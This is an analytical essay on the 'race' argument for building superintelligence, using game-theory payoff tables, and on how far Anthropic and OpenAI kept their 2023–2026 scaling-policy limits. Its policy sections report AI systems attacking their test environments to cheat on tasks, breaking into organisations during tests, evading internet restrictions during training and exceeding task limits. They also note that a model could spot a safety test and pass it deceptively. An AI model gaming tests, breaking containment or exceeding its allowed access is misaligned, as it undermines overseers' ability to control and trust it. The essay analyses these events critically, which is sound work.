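People who want to stop the development of superintelligence have motives too. Some have built careers and reputations on warning about it, and some lead organisations that raise money by doing so. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems to be strongest when a belief is central to a person's identity, and this may apply to campaigners as much as to engineers.

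Many campaigners do well on the first test, because they gave their reasons long before anyone proposed a ban. But when an argument is old, its author may have stopped checking it. Someone who warned about superintelligence twenty years ago should be able to say which parts of the warning today's AI systems have confirmed and which they have not.

The test of equal scrutiny is harder for them. A campaigner who cites the median AI researcher's 10% estimate should ask whether she would have trusted the same survey, with its 10% response rate, if the median had been 0.1%. She also has to count the people who would die during a delay, and consider whether her dread of the technology is lowering her estimate of its benefits. The test of accepting the same reason from a rival applies if she argues that nobody should act until science has ruled out disaster. She should check whether she accepts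 that argument from people who want to ban nuclear power or a new vaccine. She could fairly answer that neither threatens everybody at once, which would narrow her principle to risks of extinction.

People who demand that superintelligence be "proven safe" usually don't say what proof would be enough. A campaigner against the launch in the running case could set a stopping point by saying she would drop her objection if two independent teams put the risk below 1 in 100,000 and a public body representing the people at risk approved. If she would still object then, the 1.1% risk wasn't her reason for objecting. She may have a better reason, for instance that nobody should hand control of the world to a machine however safe it is, but then she should argue for that instead.

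## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Developers often answer calls for a halt by saying that if they stopped, someone worse would build superintelligence instead. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". The same month Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said the United States had to "make sure we move fastest on the technology". Mateusz, who cites both remarks in an analysis at the research group Convergence Analysis, says the argument became prominent in its present form only in 2024. That year Amodei and a former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, published essays urging democracies to gain a commanding lead. In September 2026 Amodei again warned that holding back could leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

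As a reason for a careful developer to build superintelligence, the race argument needs four premises:

1. If this developer holds back, others will build it anyway.
2. They will build it less safely or use it worse.
3. By joining, the developer makes the outcome safer.
4. Joining does not make everyone else go faster.

A developer that cares only about its own share of the gains needs much less. For that developer, it is enough that racing pays.

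### A game for two developers

In a simple game, two developers each choose to be cautious or to race. If they avoid catastrophe, they split 100 points, evenly if they made the same choice. If only one raced, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If there is a catastrophe, both get nothing. The table shows each developer's average score in a mild version of the game and a severe one.

| Choices | Risk, mild game | Points, mild game | Risk, severe game | Points, severe game |
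|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 2% | 49 each | 2% | 49 each |
| One races | 10% | 72 for the racer, 18 for the other | 40% | 48 for the racer, 12 for the other |
| Both race | 20% | 40 each | 60% | 20 each |

The mild game is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the rival does, a developer scores higher by racing, with 72 points instead of 49 against a cautious rival and 40 instead of 18 against a racing one. Both developers therefore race and get 40 points each, although each would have got 49 if both had been cautious.

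In the severe game, mutual caution is stable, because a developer who breaks away from it gets 48 points instead of 49. But mutual racing is stable too, because a developer who gives up while its rival races gets 12 points instead of 20. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to do whatever the other does. If *p* is the chance that the rival will be cautious, caution pays only when

$$49p + 12(1-p) > 48p + 20(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{8}{9}$$

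so a developer has to be about 89% sure of its rival.

People can therefore rush without being in a strategic race, meaning a situation where going fast is the best choice even for someone selfish. The developers in the mild game are in such a race. Those in the severe game may go just as fast, but only because each expects the other to. We can't tell which game two companies are playing just by seeing them hurry, so their hurry doesn't prove that an agreement to slow down would fail.

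The mild game also shows how a selfish case for racing differs from an unselfish one. A developer who joins a lone racer raises its own score from 18 to 40 but doubles everyone's risk from 10% to 20%. If it says it is joining to protect humanity, it has to show that its safety work would bring the risk below 10%.

### How much the winner gets

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that no country won a race for electricity, cars or computers. A few people got rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI rather than none.

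If he is right, a lone racer might get 52 points from a safe world instead of 80. In the mild game, racing against a cautious rival would then score about 47 points, less than the 49 for caution. Caution would also score higher against a racing rival, by 43 points to 40, so there would no longer be any reason to race.

Alexander makes an exception for an AI that improves itself so fast that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. He was sceptical of this when he wrote, before GPT-5, but the speed-up in AI research during 2026 has made it more plausible. However, a system that improved overnight would give its makers no time to find and correct its faults, so winning the race would matter most when the winner was least likely to control the system. He complains that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone mentions safety, but as a decisive race when someone suggests a delay.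 His argument about control is less convincing for a takeoff that lasts several months, which might give the leader both a large advantage and some time to fix mistakes.

### Races between states

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) test the case for an American race against China by accepting its assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. China would then have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the American project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if its makers lost control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it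 expected the other to.

They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, but how much trust it requires depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading of their table that best fits their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state then does better on average by holding back if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will too, compared with 89% in the severe game above. Neither set of numbers is an estimate, so we can't use them to judge how hard an agreement would be.

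Katzke and Futerman also describe beliefs that would lead a government to build superintelligence even without an agreement to break. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination as bad as extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But unless China losing control accounts for more than half of that 20%, going ahead makes extinction more likely. The choice then depends on whether foreign domination is as bad as the end of humanity, and most of the people at risk are neither American nor Chinese.

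Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead of the other. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Four situations can result:

- Both states pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing isn't worth it.
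- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain less, and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues also argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely, citing experts' warnings and opinion polls as signs that people are taking the danger more seriously. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed when it was posted. The model shows only that self-interest can favour a pause if governments fear catastrophe enough, and polls are poor evidence that governments do.

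*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that such beliefs set the winner's advantage in the model to its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement. It also criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead through controls on chip exports. But a wider lead could help, since states in the model are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

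### When the race has already begun

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that making a shared catastrophe worse doesn't make rivals wait, which seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues. Holding back doesn't protect a developer from its rival's system, so the losses from catastrophe appear on both sides of the comparison between waiting and accelerating, and cancel out. But Roussel and colleagues study a choice between racing and pausing, whereas *Strategic Preemption* starts from a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted.

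In the severe game, a second racer increases the risk from 40% to 60%, so holding back still reduces the risk even if the rival races. Suppose instead that the risk is 40% whether one developer races or both do. Racing against a rival that also races is then worth 30 points instead of 20, while holding back is still worth 12. A developer would now have to be about 95% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back became the better choice.

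This fits 2026 better in one way, because the companies were already racing. But the model also assumes that the winner takes almost everything, which Alexander disputes. It also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, yet Amodei gave the Hugging Face hack as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, then backed his proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Statements of support are easy to make, but they are still a sign that a warning can change what rivals expect of each other.

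Governments could also change the payoffs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends making developers liable for unsafe launches and making the winner share the prize. In the mild game above, a penalty of more than 23 points for racing would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. Liability could not be enforced after extinction, so it could work only if developers had to pay, or buy insurance, before the launch.

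### Would others build it, and build it worse?

Several companies are close to the frontier, so if one stopped tomorrow, the others would probably continue. The evidence that China's government would build superintelligence anyway is weaker. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. A critic whom Mateusz cites found no evidence in the commission's report that China's government sought AGI to gain a decisive advantage. In early 2025, Mateusz himself thought the Chinese Communist Party mainly wanted particular applications of AI. Later that year, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, so at least one large Chinese company wants to build it.

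Believing that someone else will build superintelligence anyway can also help make it true. The American atomic bomb prompted the Soviet Union to build its own, and an American crash programme for superintelligence might have the same effect on China. Each company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, partly because the others reason in the same way. That may be a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify refusing an agreement to stop together, because under such an agreement the others would stop too.

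The second premise, that others would do it worse, assumes that the risk depends on who builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on their book's website, that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the builder's good intentions make no difference. An AI's preferences, they write, "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". If they are right that anyone's superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, the premise fails. It is more plausible if the risk depends on how carefully the builder works, as Amodei believes.

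Suppose the developer in the running case, with its corrected risk of 1.1%, faces a careless rival whose launch would carry a 5% risk. If the rival is certain to launch otherwise, and a successful launch by the developer would stop it, going ahead cuts the danger from 5% to 1.1%. But if there is only a 20% chance that the rival will launch, waiting carries a 1% risk, slightly lower than going ahead. And if the rival launches despite the developer's system, the two risks add up to about 6%. So the developer needs evidence about what its rival is likely to do, and a credible account of how its own system would stop the rival from launching. That might require the system to exercise great power over other countries, which is one of the outcomes people fear.

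The developer's estimate of its rival's carelessness is also suspect. Every developer may think it is the careful one, and when any of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

"Worse" may also refer to politics. *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people and does not show that it threatens others. That is a fair point about military danger, but the freedom of more than a billion people in China matters too. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated", because it is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks why anyone should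 assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances.

### What a careful developer can do at the frontier

If Bostrom is right that the leader's advantage is small, a developer that leaves the frontier might delay superintelligence by only a few months. Its engineers and customers would probably go to less cautious companies. If it stays, it can study the most capable systems, show governments what those systems can do, and give rivals a standard to match. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

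Amodei makes a good case for studying real systems. In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time couldn't yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. Today's models can do both, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. In September 2026 he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same, which is some evidence that one company can raise standards for another.

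But that same commitment weakens the case for building. If outsiders can have such access to frontier models, a safety researcher can study them without working for a developer, and a group that cares most about safety doesn't need to train the most powerful model itself. A careful group could therefore do much of the useful work without adding another competitor. This doesn't justify withdrawal by every developer, because somebody still has to build the systems under study.

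The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. A company a little behind the leaders might study frontier AI without speeding anyone up, but Anthropic is no longer in that position. Alberto describes Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating progress at the frontier. A company that leads the market gives its rivals a reason to hurry, whatever its intentions. Its discoveries may also help them directly. Katzke and Futerman argue that even the Manhattan Project couldn't keep its secrets, and that American research could end up helping the countries it was meant to outpace.

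Nobody knows what the world would look like if Anthropic had never existed, so nobody can show whether the benefit of its safety work has outweighed the harm from speeding up AI development. A developer that relies on the race argument should at least estimate both.

### Is superintelligence inevitable?

The claim that rivals will build superintelligence if nobody intervenes is weaker than the claim that it is inevitable, which implies that even governments couldn't stop them. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had essentially affirmed his commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

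On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected this kind of fatalism in a post on X. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that improved itself without limits. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he also criticised "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", which treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that a good future probably requires "the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its default path.

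Wang did not say what those actions were. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Common Dreams quotes, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, adds that Wang left open whether Meta's own approach belonged to the default path. Meanwhile, Meta expected to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly because of AI.

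Wang replied to the criticism the next day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also said that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on every lab, including Meta, to devote most of its computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. That would be a real change, but it would also suit Meta, which makes its money from serving people and would gain if the leading labs slowed down.

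His posts are still useful evidence because he had little to gain by admitting that the industry has a choice. In 2023 he was urging the United States to move fastest, and in 2026 it would have been convenient for him to say that nobody could stop.

The claim of inevitability also fits badly with other things developers say. In his 2023 warning, Altman assumed that regulation could slow American companies. If so, American law can affect when superintelligence arrives, and an agreement with China might affect it much more. Somebody may well build it eventually, but that doesn't mean somebody must build it this decade, and the extra years matter if safety research is making progress. As Karpf argues, technologies tend to develop in whatever direction makes money, and regulation can change what makes money.

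Enforcing an agreement is a more serious difficulty. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The New Indian Express warns that a data centre training a more powerful AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Katzke and Futerman argued in 2024 that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but that view is harder to hold now that the same models serve customers and do AI research. Inspectors inside the companies could see much more than a satellite can, but China would have to admit them too, and its early reaction was hostile. The state-run Global Times said that Amodei's proposal was meant to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

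### Putting the race argument to the tests

The race argument gets mixed results on the tests for rationalisation. Amodei says that from the start Anthropic's founders weighed the danger of building against the danger of leaving it to others, so for Anthropic the reason may well have come before the decision. The argument about a decisive advantage over China became prominent only in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already building frontier models, so it can't explain why they began, though it might explain why they continue.

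The argument that someone else will build superintelligence anyway is unconvincing when a rival makes it. A Chinese developer could say that if it stopped, the Americans would build superintelligence first and use it to dominate China. It could quote Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An American developer who rejects this argument from a Chinese company needs to explain how its own case differs. Democratic government is a serious answer only if voters and courts would actually control the system.

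The best test of this argument is whether the developer would stop if its rivals did. A company that races only because others do loses nothing by promising to stop when they verifiably stop, and Katzke and Futerman show that such a promise can give the other side a reason to make the same one. Amodei includes a full pause as the last of four levels in his plan for cooperation with China, but in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* he calls stopping or pausing undesirable as well as infeasible. If he would oppose a pause even when everyone could be trusted to keep it, then the race isn't his only reason for building. He also wants the cures and wealth AI could bring, and he would have to defend the risk on those grounds.

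The argument still gives a developer a reason not to quit alone if it has good evidence that its rivals are close behind and more dangerous. It gives that developer no reason to go faster than it must, to oppose a verifiable agreement, or to launch a system merely because a rival might. In the running case, the developer could show that it was sincere by publishing its evidence about the rival and offering to delay its launch for as long as the rival did.

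## Whether AI developers kept the limits they set in advance

Anthropic published limits on its own work in 2023, and OpenAI followed within a few months. By 2026 their models were approaching or passing those limits, so outsiders could start to see whether the promises affected what the companies did.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Each level paired certain dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to become too capable for its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called this promise perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the policy.

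The policy also included a margin for error. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. A model that reached the warning level just after passing a test would be at most four times that level by the next test, which is still below the danger level by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5.

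Anthropic had already written in a footnote to its policy that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for its own models to do so. The policy allowed a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first.

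### How the promise changed

Anthropic has always said it would revise the policy as it learned more. The table shows the main changes and the reasons Anthropic gave for them in its announcements and in the changelog of the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold margin and allowed six months between tests instead of three | Nobody could measure the margin reliably, and frequent deadlines made the tests worse |
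| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at level 3 | Theft by a few employees would add little to the dangers at that level |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Made compulsory delays depend on competitors, and added regular risk reports with some outside review | A company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe |
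| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, approve the outside reviewers | None stated |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for AI that automates research | The threshold should detect runaway acceleration |

Anthropic made some of these changes soon after it had trouble meeting the old rules. In a log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The next version relaxed both rules. The change to insider security took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first switched on its level 3 safeguards.

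The policy's position on competitors also reversed in stages. By 2025 it said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company had released a similarly dangerous model without them, which is close to what the 2023 footnote ruled out. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

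Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. It requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier has contained the risk, Anthropic must wait until it has done at least as well.

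It is possible that neither situation will ever arise. If Bostrom is right that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. A single careless competitor also cancels the duty to match the others. If every company adopted this policy and all were equally advanced, none would have to wait if none had contained the risk, but if all except one had contained it, the last would have to do so too. The policy therefore helps to maintain good behaviour once every company has started it, but it doesn't oblige any company to go first.

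### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and politicians had come to care more about competitiveness. Third, the company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. One research group had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

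Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for this, because a company that quietly changes what counts as failure is harder to catch than one that announces it is withdrawing a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, similarly argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

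The three reasons support some parts of the change better than others. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to replace fixed tests with a broader argument about safety, but a poor reason to go ahead when that argument fails. The third reason is that some safeguards may be impossible for one company, but the 2023 policy included a promise to pause in exactly that situation.

That leaves the race argument. According to version 3.0, if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This may be correct, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and made the promise anyway. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". So it dropped the promise before it was tested, because it expected the promise to become a burden.

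### A threshold that keeps moving

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as it then stood. It added that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the company's policy replaced the threshold, and Anthropic clarified the new one in April and revised it in July.

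Under the July definition, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding standard, since in Anthropic's example ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 a year, and doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). Anthropic also said the second condition isn't met if AI speeds research up dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady.

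That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration. But METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be above or below 2. METR's baseline may also differ from the policy's, so its estimate can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. With an estimate this close to 2, a small change in the definition could determine whether it has.

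### What OpenAI had promised at the Critical level

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
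- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that the company had no such standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

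Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argued in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework didn't commit OpenAI to any particular safety practice. The framework does leave a lot to judgement, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached it

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 18 August, it described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had put Astra's training and testing under its strictest security rules and was monitoring every use of the model with tools. Many Astra projects and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained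 on hold until they met those rules. Smaller training runs continued.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this was OpenAI's first Critical rating and that the company would limit access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI approved the release 25 days after it suspected that the model was Critical.

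Whether this kept the promise depends on how one reads "halt further development". On a generous reading it did, because OpenAI specified new safeguards in August and let work resume only where they were in place. That reading is defensible, since the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's development on 7 August, and it didn't. OpenAI also wrote the standard, decided that its safeguards met it and approved the release within the same few weeks. The expected update to the framework seems to have come too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the revision was under way in August, but the September announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

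OpenAI did publish some evidence for its decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 1 request in about 12. OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face hack, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and a model that recognised the second test as a trap would also have scored zero.

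Both companies had left their highest levels largely blank, understandably, because nobody knew what safeguards such models would need. A promise to stop until the safeguards are adequate restrains a company much less if the company decides what counts as adequate after the model exists.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

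The last condition prevents two companies that both follow this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, because each must keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But one reckless company without such a rule could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Suppose a rival launched a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe. A developer that had limited itself to 0.1% could accept 4.9% and still be the more careful of the two. The only other check would be OpenAI's judgement about the overall risk. That judgement should be easy when the risk is extinction, since a second dangerous system adds almost as much danger as the first. OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't invoke the clause.

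### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both voluntarily paused some of their work in the six months after a February 2026 article about Anthropic's new policy. The article, in the AI policy publication Transformer, was headlined "The end of voluntary pauses".

| What stopped | What prompted it | Did an earlier written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, in summer | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partly: the framework required a halt at the Critical level, but not after a hack |
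| OpenAI's largest planned training run, until 28 August | New security and safety requirements were not yet in place | Arguably, if the halt applied as soon as OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | No: its compulsory delays depended on competitors |
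| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models, in September | An agent got past internet restrictions during training | No specific rule |
| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task | In general terms: the framework forbade release without sufficient safeguards |

Anthropic described its pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing the break-ins. Its policy didn't require the pause, but had stated since April that the company might stop work in cases the rules didn't cover. News agencies explained OpenAI's September pause differently. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent in the table, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street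 Journal, reported why OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI later said only that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

The companies gave something up by making these decisions. OpenAI says that its new security work brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power that model uses. Shelving a finished product just before its release is the strongest example, because commercial pressure usually pushes a company to launch. That decision came only weeks after OpenAI had judged Astra safe enough to release, so the earlier approval hadn't committed the company to approving the next version.

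But the pauses were short. Two weeks is about 3% of the 1.3-year pause that Bostrom recommends in his main example. Most of the pauses also followed a failure, usually one that outsiders had discovered or would soon hear about. A limit set in advance is meant to stop a developer before an accident, and there is little evidence that written limits did this in 2026. The best possible example is OpenAI's delay of its largest run, but the hack and the threshold were both reasons to wait, so nobody can tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

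### Calls to slow down

Some employees of AI developers wanted more than short pauses. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for a slower pace, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first, because the other two need partners.

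In February, Anthropic said it was dropping its promise because pausing alone doesn't work. Its call seven months later for everyone to slow down together fits that reason, since a company that only wanted to be free of the promise would have had less reason to ask. But Anthropic was also ahead by then, and a general slowdown might protect its position, so the essay doesn't settle why it dropped the promise.

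OpenAI made similar proposals. In September, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported, it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* describes a later OpenAI proposal that would make developers prove their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new level of ability, starting with proof that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but accepts that such scores can't show whether anyone can control the model. It also sets a loose stopping point by saying that giving up superintelligence would be better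 than risking the loss of human control, but it gives no probability of losing control at which it would stop.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which implies that each company can hold back when it sees a problem. Relying on companies to restrain themselves works only if every company judges its own system well, which is the difficulty behind the unilateralist's curse.

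President Trump objected for a different reason. He believes whoever wins AI wins, and he promised never to "stifle" it. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. His fear of losing to China is not a reason to reject rules that China would also follow, and the two governments agreed in September to hold talks about AI.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Outside auditors could still help, because the main weakness of the companies' frameworks is that each company judges itself. But an auditor who can check whether a company followed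 its rules may have no power to stop the company from changing them.

### Learning or convenience

A company will offer a respectable reason for changing a promise whether it has learned something or wants to escape the promise. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that a company that has learned something always has a plausible reason, while one that wants to escape finds one 90% of the time. Hearing a plausible reason should then raise our confidence that the company has learned something from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%.

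The timing of a change is stronger evidence than the reason given for it. Suppose that a quarter of the changes companies make because they learned something loosen a limit just before it would have stopped something, compared with three-quarters of the changes they make for convenience. If a change with a plausible reason loosened a limit at such a moment, our confidence that the company had learned something would fall from 53% to about 27%. These numbers are invented, and the real difference may be smaller, because companies learn most about a rule when they first try to apply it. Anthropic, for example, couldn't have known that its sixfold margin was unmeasurable until it tried to measure it.

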